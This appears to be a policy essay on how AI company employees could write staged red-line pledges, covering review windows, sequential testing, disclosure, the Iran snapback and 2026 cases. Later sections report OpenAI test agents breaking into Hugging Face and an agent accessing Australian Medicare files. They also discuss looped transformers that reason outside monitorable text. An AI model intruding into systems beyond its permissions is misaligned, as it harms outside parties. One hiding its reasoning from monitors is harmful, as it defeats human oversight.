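The calculation is most likely to go wrong when the review isn't independent. Signatories can base their first check on what they happen to see, but the review will often rely on records and explanations from the company. A company that has crossed the line has a strong reason to make this evidence look innocent, and it knows which suspicion it has to dispel.

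Suppose the review confirms only half of the real crossings (s = 0.5) and still wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the false alarms. It then dismisses 45 of the 90 real crossings that the first check flagged, raising total misses from 10 to 55. Even if the delay does no harm, waiting is better than acting at once only if F is above 0.31B, five times the earlier figure.

A review is the best of the three options when F is within the range given in the table. Signatories should act at once if F is below that range and ignore the flag if F is above it.

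| Benefit left after the window | Review confirms 90% of real crossings | Review confirms 50% of real crossings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06B to 2.25B | 0.31B to 1.25B |
| Half | 0.34B to 1.13B | 0.47B to 0.63B |
| None | Never | Never |

If the review is weak and the delay does a lot of harm, the review is worth the delay only when F is between 0.47B and 0.63B. Drafters will rarely know F precisely enough to tell whether it falls in that range.

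The review can also lead signatories to confirm a false suspicion. An honest company may be unable to show proof of its innocence because it has promised an evaluator confidentiality. If this happened in 60 per cent of innocent cases, and the review still caught 90 per cent of real crossings, the review could be the best choice only while at least two-thirds of the benefit remained. In the worst case, the review only re-examines the same evidence, so it confirms every flag, true or false, and wastes the time.

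The disputed dismissals at OpenAI show how hard it can be to establish the facts from a company's own account. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI accused the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and a spokesperson cited an internal investigation. Alexander writes that the accusations now seem to be false. A colleague could not have told which account was right from OpenAI's statement alone, because it did not identify the organisation or the information.

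Sometimes even the company can't check how its AI is used. The Next Web reports that when the Pentagon runs Google's AI on a classified network cut off from Google's systems, Google cannot see the queries, the outputs or the decisions based on them, and has to rely on assurances from Pentagon leaders. If a pledge's red line covered military uses of that kind, signatories would learn almost nothing from Google's answers, even if Google answered every question honestly.

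Economists have studied similar conflicts of interest in drug approval, where the company that wants approval also runs the trials. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) analyse how an interested party gathers evidence to persuade an evaluator, and their 2014 draft also considers what happens when that party withholds information. They find that letting the interested party decide can be best overall if information is costly enough to obtain. This result is a poor guide for pledges because it counts only the two parties' interests, while red lines usually exist to prevent harm to other people. Signatories are better off seeking evidence the company does not control, such as direct confirmation from the outside evaluator.

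### Sequential testing and quickest detection

Since the 1940s, statisticians have studied when to decide and when to gather more evidence. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed a sequential test in which each new item of evidence changes the odds between two explanations. The investigator decides in advance what risk of each error to accept, then acts on one explanation if the odds rise above an upper limit, acts on the other if they fall below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps collecting evidence.

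In the invented figures, the odds that an event is a real crossing start at 1 to 9. A check is 4.5 times as likely to flag a real crossing as an innocent event, so one flag raises the odds to 1 to 2. If a review then confirms the flag, the odds rise to 9 to 4. If it clears the company, they fall to 1 to 16. Signatories who wanted to be 90 per cent sure before stopping work would need a third positive result.

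Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer observations on average. This is a reason to treat a pledge's review window as a maximum. If the evaluator confirms on the second day that the evaluation took place, the signatories have no reason to keep the review open for another week.

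A deadline alone does not encourage an early decision. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines tests in which a finding is worth the same at any time before a deadline. In one standard case, with normally distributed data, the test with the best chance of reaching a finding never does so before the last moment. Signatories who care only about being right when the review period ends would likewise tend to use all of it, so they need to count each day's delay as a harm.

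Employees may also not know when the disputed act will be finished. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) deals with a related problem, in which the deadline for collecting an uncertain reward is random. As a rough illustration, suppose a training run has a 5 per cent chance of finishing on any given day, and a stoppage achieves nothing once the run has finished. After ten days, about 60 per cent of the expected benefit is left, and F must be above 0.29B for the original review to be worth the wait.

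Wald's test suits a review of whether something has happened. Employees who monitor a company for months have a different problem, because the company may cross the line at any time. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains Albert Shiryaev's method for detecting such changes. After each observation, the method updates the probability that a change has occurred, and it raises the alarm once that probability passes a set level. The level minimises the average delay plus the weighted probability of a false alarm, where the weight corresponds to F, measured in units of delay.

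In one set of their simulations, the change had a 1 per cent chance of occurring at each step and shifted the average reading by one standard deviation. With a lenient alarm level, 12.2 per cent of alarms were false and the average delay was 6.9 observations. With a stricter level, only 0.56 per cent were false and the delay was 13.9 observations. Doubling the delay cut the share of false alarms by a factor of about 22. But in a single example where the shift was only a tenth of a standard deviation, the change took around 500 observations to detect. Caution adds little delay when the evidence is clear and a great deal when it is weak, so vague answers from a company are a serious problem even if none of them is false.

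*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, calls a detector that raises the alarm too readily "trigger-happy". The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the average time before a false alarm as one measure of this. With the invented error rates, if one company produced 20 suspicious events a year, signatories using only the first check would have a false alarm about every three months. Adding an independent review would lengthen the interval to about 17 months.

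Neither theory fits a pledge exactly. Their standard forms assume that the source of the data doesn't react to being observed, whereas a company can choose what to reveal. Shiryaev's method also assigns the same penalty to every step of delay, but waiting during a training run may do little harm until the day the run finishes, when nearly all the harm occurs.

### Reviews that never end

An opponent of staging could argue that a review lets a company raise doubts indefinitely. The company can nearly always produce another document or suggest another innocent explanation, and each request for a few more days sounds reasonable. After several rounds, the signatories, who began by demanding an explanation, have to prove their own case.

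The arithmetic supports this worry. Suppose the company obtains one review after another, and a single favourable result ends the matter. If each review independently confirms half of the real crossings, the 90 that the first check flagged fall to 45 after one review, 23 after two and 11 after three. False alarms fall from 180 to about one over the same three reviews. The pledge would look excellent to anyone who counted only false alarms, but it would miss almost nine in ten real crossings.

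People may also ask for more certainty than the stakes justify. De Rooij and colleagues found that most doctors said they would not treat possible tuberculosis if its probability was below 20 to 50 per cent. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and its treatment put the threshold at about 2 to 3 per cent. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they allow. The calculations may also leave out real pressures, such as scarce resources. Employees deciding whether to stop work could have a similar bias, since they would cause the disruption if they stopped over a false alarm, but would only have failed to prevent a crossing if they kept working.

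Wiblin describes a proposal for government action that has the same weakness. He says Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill under which the government could halt the training of a model only by proving an imminent risk in court and showing that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would lapse after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the entire case again to renew it. Signatories would be in much the same position if their pledge required them to establish a crossing again after every reply from the company.

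The objection is convincing against a review that the company can prolong, but much weaker against a single review of fixed length, because the waiting condition already accounts for missed crossings and lost time through s and d. Signatories can also decide beforehand to treat a refusal to answer as evidence of a crossing, not as a reason to extend the review. If companies that have crossed the line refuse 50 per cent of the time and innocent ones refuse 20 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of a crossing from 33 to 56 per cent. Full action is then justified unless the harm from a false alarm is more than 1.25 times the good that the action can still do.

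## Writing the steps from warning to full action

For each step of a staged pledge, the drafter has to decide what triggers it, what the signatories do, what the company can do to close it, and what happens if the company does nothing. Drafters can easily leave gaps while everyone is on good terms. In the invented pledge, for example, nobody has yet decided whether one signatory's glimpse of a large job on the cluster is enough to start the process, or who judges the company's answer.

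### The private warning

Neither side loses much from a private warning, so a fairly weak suspicion can justify one, but a second person should look at the evidence first. When they sign, the 150 signatories could elect a panel of three to do this. Any signatory could report a suspicion to the panel, which would write to the company if two members found it plausible.

A panel also partly protects the person who noticed the problem. Astral Codex Ten warns that companies can easily identify a whistleblower who first complained internally, and that they check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked. A warning that names the exact job and the hour somebody saw it could identify that person, so the panel should describe the suspicion in terms dozens of employees could have used.

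Keeping the warning private lets an honest company clear up a misunderstanding without embarrassment. Publicity puts more pressure on a company but also provokes it more. In an interview with Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, JS Tan, co-author of a book on the tech workers' movement, credits Google's retreat on Project Maven to the public exposure that the staff's open letter brought. He adds that technology bosses later got fed up with being told how to run their businesses and began retaliating against workers who wrote such letters. A drafter can therefore hold publicity back for a later step.

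The company closes this step by giving an explanation that the panel can check. The most likely failure is that friendly talks never end. A manager asks for a meeting, then for a second one with somebody better informed, and nobody on the panel wants to be rude. The pledge should fix a date on which the written demand goes out unless the panel has closed the matter. The panel should also write down what the signatories saw, and when, before it sends the warning, because the warning will alert a company that has something to hide.

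### The written demand for an explanation

The demand goes to a named executive when the warning period ends, with a copy to all signatories. It contains specific questions, a list of the documents that would answer them, and a deadline. A question is useful only if some possible answer would clear the company. Otherwise the demand is just an accusation, and an honest company has no reason to reply.

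The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. This assurance may well have been true, but a colleague who wanted to check it had no document naming the assessors, giving a signing date or describing the access they would get.

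OpenAI said less about the dismissals themselves, citing privacy and saying it did not think a back and forth would be productive. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, says the company gave him its reason in conversation but put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI also alleged a further breach of trust that the letter had not mentioned. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company did not claim to have told the researchers what this breach was.

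For the invented pledge, the panel could replace vague questions with checkable ones as follows.

| Vague question | Specific question | Document that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone evaluate the model? | Which outside organisation evaluated it, and on what dates? | A letter from the evaluator to the panel |
| Is this a large run? | Which jobs above the agreed size have started since 1 March? | The cluster's scheduling records |
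| Was the evaluation thorough? | Which version did the evaluator test, and with what access? | The part of the contract that sets out the work |
| Will you put this right? | Has the run stopped, and who can confirm it? | Records showing that the job is no longer running |

The company meets the demand by supplying the documents before the deadline. Companies will probably fail this step most often by sending a long, courteous reply that leaves some questions unanswered. The pledge should specify that an unanswered question counts as a refusal. Otherwise the panel has to write again, which gives the company more time.

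### What silence proves

The case for counting silence against a company comes from the economics of disclosure. Suppose companies' evaluations are scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A company can show its score or keep quiet, but cannot forge it. If every company kept quiet, staff would assume the average, 50, so each company with a score above 50 would do better to show it. The remaining silent companies would average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too, and the process would continue until only a company with the worst score had nothing to gain by disclosing. Sanford Grossman reached this result in 1981, as did Milgrom independently in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

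The result holds only if the company has the information, the audience knows that it does, disclosure costs nothing, and the audience assumes the worst of anyone who stays quiet. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, calls this attitude "sophisticated skepticism" and explains that it is a mistake when some sellers have no information and cannot prove it. A buyer can then infer much less from a seller's silence.

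A company that has a good evaluation but cannot release it for security reasons is in a similar position. Suppose that a quarter of companies must stay silent whatever their score. In the example above, every other company with a score below 33 will then stay silent too. Half of the silent companies will be choosing to hide a low score, and staff cannot tell which ones. If only 1 per cent of companies had to stay silent, only companies scoring below about 9 would choose to hide their scores, and they would make up 90 per cent of the silent ones.

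A drafter can therefore make silence more informative by giving innocent companies a safe way to answer. The evaluator could confirm the dates to an independent lawyer who tells the panel only "yes" or "no", or the company could black out the technical parts of a contract. In the earlier illustration, 20 per cent of innocent companies refused to answer, and a refusal raised the probability of a crossing to 56 per cent. If a confidential route cut that share to 5 per cent, a refusal would raise the probability to 83 per cent. Silence should carry little weight for a red line about classified work, because the law may forbid any answer.

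Even companies with good news and no need for secrecy sometimes keep quiet. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites one study in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and another in which the highest-rated restaurants did not display their hygiene ratings. One explanation, from Harbaugh and To (2005), is that announcing good news can make the sender look bad if the standard is easy to meet or people already expect the sender to do well. In their model, everyone discloses when the standard is hard or fine enough, or when expectations are low enough. A company proud of its safety record might dismiss the question "Do you evaluate your models?", but it would have less reason to refuse to give the date of one evaluation. Harbaugh and To also find that a duty to disclose can help the sender, because giving an answer that everyone must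 give does not make the sender look anxious. Signatories could use this argument to persuade a company to agree in advance to answer such demands.

### The review window

The review window opens when the company replies or its deadline to reply passes, whichever comes first. The panel contacts the evaluator, compares the answers with what signatories know from their own work and invites colleagues to point out mistakes. It then sends the signatories a short written finding stating whether the evidence confirms the crossing, clears the company or leaves the question open.

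The company can close the review by proving that it did not cross the line. If it did, it can close the review only by undoing the crossing as far as possible, which in the invented case means halting the run until an outsider has done the evaluation. A promise to arrange an evaluation next month should not be enough, because the signatories would have to give up their deadline before seeing whether the company kept its word.

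The review can fail because the panel lacks the expertise to judge the answers, or because its members all trust, or all distrust, the same executives. An independent member would help with both problems. The most serious failure is a review that ends without a clear answer, because what happens next then depends on what the pledge's drafters wrote about the last day of the review period.

### The default at expiry

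When the window ends, the drafters can have full action begin unless a vote stops it, or only if a vote approves it. Unions normally use the second rule. About 14,000 contract security guards, whose workplaces include the California offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, authorised a strike in September 2026, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). Without that vote, they would have kept working.

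Requiring a vote to continue work rather than a vote to stop it can change the outcome, even if every signatory's opinion stays the same. Suppose that 60 of the 150 signatories want to stop work, 40 don't, and 50 are too busy, frightened or undecided to vote. If either vote needs a majority of all signatories, which is 76, neither side can win. Work therefore stops if the rule requires a vote to continue, and continues if the rule requires a vote to stop.

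The default also determines who benefits from doubt. In the invented figures used earlier, employees flag 270 events, of which 90 are real crossings. Suppose the review leaves 30 per cent of each kind open, or 27 real crossings and 54 false alarms. Acting on all of them is worthwhile only if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, even before allowing for the harm from delay. But companies can influence which cases stay open. If the default is inaction, a company that has crossed the line needs only to prevent a clear finding. If 60 per cent of such companies managed this, the open cases would include 54 real crossings, as many as the false alarms. If the default is action, an innocent company has a strong reason to prove its innocence. If this cut the open false alarms to 18, most open cases would be real crossings even if their number stayed at 27.

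Starting full action by default, without a further vote, is better when that action is a limited stoppage and companies that haven't crossed a red line can usually prove it. A vote to start is safer for a joint resignation, which employees can't repeat, and for red lines where companies often have honest reasons for secrecy. Action by default could draw people into a stoppage that most of them no longer support. The right to withdraw and the activation threshold reduce this danger, but the company could try to block the action by getting enough people to withdraw.

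### The Iran snapback

The best-known example of action by default is the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions, and the clause was meant to restore the sanctions if Iran broke those limits. The periods below come from the agreement and from UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed it.

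| Stage | Time allowed | If nobody resolves the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A joint commission of the parties discusses the complaint | 15 days, or longer if all agree | A party may take it further |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both, consider it | 15 days, or longer for the ministers if all agree | It returns to the joint commission |
| The joint commission considers the board's opinion | Up to 5 days | The complaining party may notify the Security Council, but need not |
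| The Security Council votes on continuing the sanctions relief | 30 days from notification | The sanctions return |

Normally the Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto to impose sanctions, so Russia or China could have blocked them. Under the clause, the Council instead votes on whether the relief should continue, and any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto that resolution. Members can't stall by declining to propose it, because the Council's president must do so if no member has within 10 days.

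The earlier stages have the opposite default. If the time runs out, nobody has to go to the Council, and the agreement stays in force, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back* notes that the agreement also set no limit on the number or length of extensions. France, Germany and Britain opened these stages on 14 January 2020 in response to Iranian breaches. The parties extended the discussions on 23 January and again, indefinitely, on 4 February, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*.

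On 28 August 2025 the three European governments notified the Council, which started the 30 days. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes what followed. South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced the required resolution on 8 September. Two days later the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, announced a deal with Iran to resume cooperation. The deal set no deadlines for Iran, and nobody could have verified its implementation before the 30 days ended. On 19 September four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained.

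Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which the Council rejected on 26 September, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned on schedule at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of 27 September.

A dispute between the same parties thus went unresolved for years under one default and ended in 30 days under the other. The comparison slightly overstates the clause's effect, because the European governments were more willing to act by 2025 anyway. In 2020 they still hoped to restore the agreement through talks, but by 2025 inspectors had lost access to Iran's nuclear sites. Without the clause, though, the three governments would have needed Russia and China to agree.

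A concession in the last days may be sincere but impossible to check, so a pledge should say that only completed steps count. It should also say who may start the process. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and tried to use the clause in 2020, but most Council members dismissed the attempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) explains that the agreement had no withdrawal clause and that the resolution did not cover a government that had stopped carrying out its commitments. The same argument could arise over a signatory who has withdrawn from a pledge or left the company. That person could still supply evidence, but the report should have to come from a current signatory.

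Resolution 2231 also lets the complaining state end the process alone by telling the Council that the other side has resolved the issue. That power is reasonable for a government, but giving it to a single employee would be dangerous because a manager could end the process by winning over one person. The panel or a majority of signatories should hold it instead.

### Full action

Under action by default, full action begins when the window ends if enough signatories remain. The panel announces their number, and the signatories stop capability work for a month. The pledge should state what the company can do to end the stoppage early, such as halting the run and admitting an evaluator. Otherwise the company gains nothing by conceding once the stoppage has begun.

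A default can create a duty to act, but people still have to carry it out. After the snapback, Britain had to reimpose the measures itself, including sanctions on 121 people and organisations, as the UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025) records. In a pledge, signatories who never meant to stop work could stay in until the last day and then keep working. Asking each signatory for explicit confirmation shortly before the deadline would reveal some of them, and anyone who failed to confirm could count as having withdrawn. But silence would then lead to inaction again, so a drafter has to choose between knowing who will act and having a default that works without replies.

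Full action can also go as planned and still not change the other side's conduct. Iran had not let inspectors back in when the sanctions returned, and it responded by moving to suspend its new deal with the agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A company might similarly wait out the month and then stop answering the panel's questions.

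### Mild first steps and cheap violations

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found that many of those that lasted punished a first offence lightly and repeated offences more heavily. A light penalty reminds an offender that others are watching, but does not drive away somebody who made a mistake. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) recommends something similar for regulators. In their enforcement pyramid, the regulator starts with persuasion, moves up through warnings and fines if the company does not cooperate, and takes away its licence only as a last resort. They argue that persuasion works better when the company knows that the regulator is able and willing to impose harsher penalties.

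A staged pledge is closer to the pyramid than to Ostrom's sanctions, which grow with the offender's record. A pledge escalates within a single dispute, depending on how the company responds. That difference limits what we can learn about pledges from experiments on her idea.

Van Klingeren and Buskens (2023) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*. Participants in a laboratory shared a resource that each could overuse at the others' expense, and they could punish one another. The researchers compared strict sanctions with graduated ones, in which the penalty depended on how often the offender had broken the rules before. They also compared imposing the sanctions themselves with letting the participants choose them. Graduated sanctions were more effective in the long term, but the results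 only partly supported an advantage for chosen sanctions. The second finding gives signatories a weak reason to write their own steps instead of copying others'.

Other tests are less informative. In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) found that graduated sanctions emerged in a computer simulation when a simulated planner set the policy. Paterson (2023) had three groups play a version of the board game Catan with a shared resource. The resource almost always collapsed under the ordinary rules but not when the rules included Ostrom's eight principles for managing shared resources. Since graduated sanctions are only one of the eight, the result doesn't isolate their effect.

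In these experiments, each person can do a little damage many times. A company may need to train a dangerous model only once to do harm, so a system that relies on learning from repeated penalties could take effect too late.

Critics can also object that a mild first step leads a company to expect little penalty for early violations. The history of the Iran agreement lends some support to this objection. The European governments first complained formally in January 2020, and by September 2025 Iran's stock of enriched uranium was 48 times the agreed limit, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025). However, the United States had abandoned the agreement and restored its own sanctions in 2018, so Iran had reasons to exceed the limits that were unrelated to a weak European response.

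The objection is right about a pledge in which a warning is the penalty for a first crossing, because a company can then cross the line once and receive only an awkward letter. It is much weaker if the warning is only a way to find out what happened, and a company that has crossed the line can close the matter only by halting the run and getting the evaluation done, because the company then loses the time it hoped to save. A drafter can also skip the warning for any further suspicion once the panel has confirmed a crossing, which borrows the useful part of Ostrom's principle. Some violations will still go unpunished, because a company can cross the line, finish quickly and apologise.

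### Alexander's looped transformer

The strike agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic staff that Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten is the last step of a longer example, which is the closest anyone has come to describing a staged response at an AI company. He imagines OpenAI's leaders ordering researchers to switch to a looped transformer. This kind of model passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out in words that people can monitor. Organised staff might first ask further questions, or they might jointly refuse to work on it. If Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that Anthropic would otherwise build one first, OpenAI's organised staff would ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic started building one.

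Here the staff hardly need a review to learn whether the company is building the model, since it has asked them to build it. They would ask whether anyone could still monitor it, and they could usefully demand test results from a smaller version. Refusing to build it is also milder than full action, because researchers carry on with their other work. This makes the refusal easier to join, but the company can give the task to somebody else.

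A weakness of Alexander's sequence is that staff consult their peers only after management raises the threat of competition, an argument they could easily foresee. When OpenAI answered the dismissed researchers' letter, it said that preserving the ability to monitor models "requires an industry-wide commitment", according to the Financial Express. Signatories would do better to approach colleagues at other companies during the review window, so they have an answer ready before they refuse. Alexander concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model. He also sets no deadline, so if Anthropic's staff hesitated, OpenAI's staff would have no rule for whether to keep refusing.

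### A model clause

The following clause is for the invented pledge. A, B and C stand for numbers of days, and a complete pledge would also need to deal with standstill and bypass.

1. The company crosses the red line if it starts a training run above the agreed size before an outside evaluator has completed the promised evaluation.
2. Any current signatory may report a suspected crossing to the panel of three. If two members find it plausible, the panel warns the company in private.
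3. If the panel has not closed the matter within A days of the warning, it sends the company written questions and lists the documents that would answer them. It also names an independent person who can receive confidential evidence, and it sends every signatory a copy of the demand.
4. The company has B days to reply. The panel counts an unanswered question against the company unless the independent person confirms that the law forbids an answer.
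5. The panel then has C days to test the answers and send signatories its finding. Nobody may extend this period.
6. The panel closes the matter early if two members find that no crossing took place, or that the company has halted the run until an outside evaluator completes the evaluation. A promise to halt it later is not enough.
7. If the matter is still open after C days, all remaining signatories stop capability work for one month, unless a majority of them have voted against it. Signatories may withdraw until then, and if fewer than 100 remain, nobody has to stop.
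8. The stoppage ends early if the company meets the conditions in clause 6. Once the panel has confirmed a crossing, it answers any later suspicion with a written demand and no warning.

The seventh clause makes a stoppage easier to cancel through withdrawals than by a vote. With 150 signatories, cancelling it takes either 76 votes or 51 withdrawals. A company that wants to prevent the stoppage will therefore focus on persuading people to leave the pledge.

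## Setting the length of the review window

A review window must be long enough for signatories to establish the facts and short enough to end before the company completes the disputed act. It should end some days earlier, because a stoppage that begins on the last day of a training run achieves very little. If the facts take longer to establish than the act takes to finish, no length meets both requirements, and a review cannot protect that red line. The drafter then has to set the red line at an earlier point, choose one that is easier to check, or do without a review.

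Both demands apply to the whole wait between the panel's warning and full action, which is A + B + C days in the model clause. That includes the time before the panel starts testing the company's answers. If each of the three steps lasts a week, the window is three weeks, and the company can keep training throughout.

Events at AI companies in 2026 give some idea of how fast the facts can emerge and how fast a disputed act can go ahead.

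### How long the facts take

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began investigating a related attack on its own systems on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were behind the breach.

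It therefore took four days from the public disclosure to find out whose agents they were. Hugging Face heard this from OpenAI roughly ten days after the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Explaining how and why the agents did it took much longer. OpenAI (2026) first described the incident publicly on 21 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) shows that OpenAI had said little more by 29 July. That day OpenAI announced that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing how the models had behaved. OpenAI also revised its own account in the meantime, and a blogger who looked for outside findings on 16 August found none, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood analysis appeared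 on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents' role.

A panel of signatories could be faster than this. It doesn't need to publish anything, whereas the two reports came to 37 and 91 pages, and OpenAI knew enough by 5 August to present some findings at a security conference. But the investigators had advantages a panel might lack, since OpenAI had asked for their help and was investigating the incident itself. Their answer was still incomplete, because OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the trouble began earlier. Signatories who wanted to know whether managers had ignored the earlier warning signs would still have been waiting after 37 days.

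The wording of a red line therefore greatly affects how long the review takes. A red line such as "The company's agents broke into an outside system" raises the kind of question that took four days to answer. One such as "The company was careless about its agents" would need something closer to the full investigation, and people could still disagree about the answer.

A second incident bears on when the review window should open. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of this on 10 September, 84 days later. Those 84 days are a poor measure of how long an investigation takes, because they include any time before OpenAI noticed the access and any time it spent deciding what to report. But if a four-week window had opened on the day of the access, it would have closed on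 16 July, eight weeks before the government received the report. The window should instead open when the panel sends its warning, although the company may have had a long head start by then, so a late discovery leaves less time for the review.

### How soon the act can be over

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, had reached the critical level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's risk framework. It confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. On 3 September, 27 days after the first statement, it began releasing the model, at first to selected customers.

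Suppose a pledge had set its red line at releasing a model with critical cyber capability. A review that opened on 7 August and took as long as the Hugging Face investigation would have ended on 13 September, ten days after the release began. Signatories who waited only for OpenAI's confirmation would have had two days left before the release began.

| What people were waiting for | From | To | Days |
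|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agents attacked Hugging Face | 16 July | 20 July | 4 |
| A full account of the attack | 20 July | 26 August | 37 |
| A report to Australia of the Medicare access | 18 June | 10 September | 84 |
| Confirmation of Astra's critical cyber capability | 7 August | 1 September | 25 |
| The start of Astra's release | 7 August | 3 September | 27 |

A different red line would have avoided most of this wait. If the pledge had covered any model for which the company "cannot rule out" critical capability, OpenAI's own statement would have shown on 7 August that the line had been crossed. The signatories could then have spent the review asking which safeguards the company would have in place before release. But such a line will sometimes cover models that turn out to be less dangerous.

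During those 27 days, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, so the company's own review had some effect before an outside review could have finished. Delay does less harm if the company restrains itself in the meantime. But OpenAI decided which work met the controls, and the pause did not prevent the release.

The 27-day figure also depends on which act is disputed. A stoppage that began on 4 September could still have affected the wider release, because the first customers were a limited group. If the red line had been training such a model at all, most of the training was probably finished before 7 August, and a review starting then could not have protected that line.

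### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The closest thing to a staged escalation at an AI company in 2026 was a campaign for union recognition, which obliges an employer to bargain with a union. In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind in London, many of whom objected to military uses of Google's AI, voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the CWU's letter gave management 10 working days to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, or to take another step, such as agreeing to mediated talks. Otherwise the unions would start a legal process to force recognition.

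A possible later step was a "research strike", in which staff would stop work on improvements to Google's Gemini models. An employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*) that staff would discuss one if the company ignored concerns that the union raised in negotiations. Nobody committed to a strike or set a date for one.

Google replied on 19 May, refusing recognition but offering talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Under UK rules, that offer opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend by agreement (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). The unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the official body that handles recognition disputes, on 12 November.

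| Date in 2026 | Step | Weeks since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | The unions give Google 10 working days to reply | 0 |
| 19 May | Google refuses recognition but offers talks | 2 |
| Mid-June | The 20 working days for talks run out, unless extended | 6 |
| 12 November | The unions apply to the Central Arbitration Committee | 27 |
| 1 December | Staff have still not voted | 30 |

The two sides disagree about the talks. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report in WIRED, quotes a CWU officer who says management left the meetings to personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson says the company acted in good faith from the start.

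The deadline worked as written, because Google answered at about the time it was due and offered mediated talks, which was one of the answers the letter had invited. The dates don't prove that Google used the talks to get around the deadline. The unions may also have wanted the extra months, since they need support in a ballot and a CWU spokesperson predicted in CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) that more staff would join during the discussions. Rushing to a ballot can lose it, but a different union lost one at the games company Rockstar even after meeting management for four months before agreeing to it. The vote on 26 November was 75.3 to 24.7 per cent against the union, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026).

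The ten days limited how long Google could take to reply, but they didn't end in a step with serious consequences, and nothing limited how long the dispute could last. When each period ran out, the next available step was another procedure with its own timeline. In May the CWU expected a ballot "in the coming months", and in November the staff leading the campaign expected the same.

The wait may continue after the committee accepts an application. It accepts most at the opening stage, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Annual Report 2024-25*, but then invites the parties to agree on which employees the union would represent. When Wikimedia Foundation staff in Britain and their employer could not agree, the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to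 arbitration* (2026). A slower case, over an Apple shop in Cambridge, took more than a year. The CWU applied on 15 May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) rejected the application on 1 June 2026.

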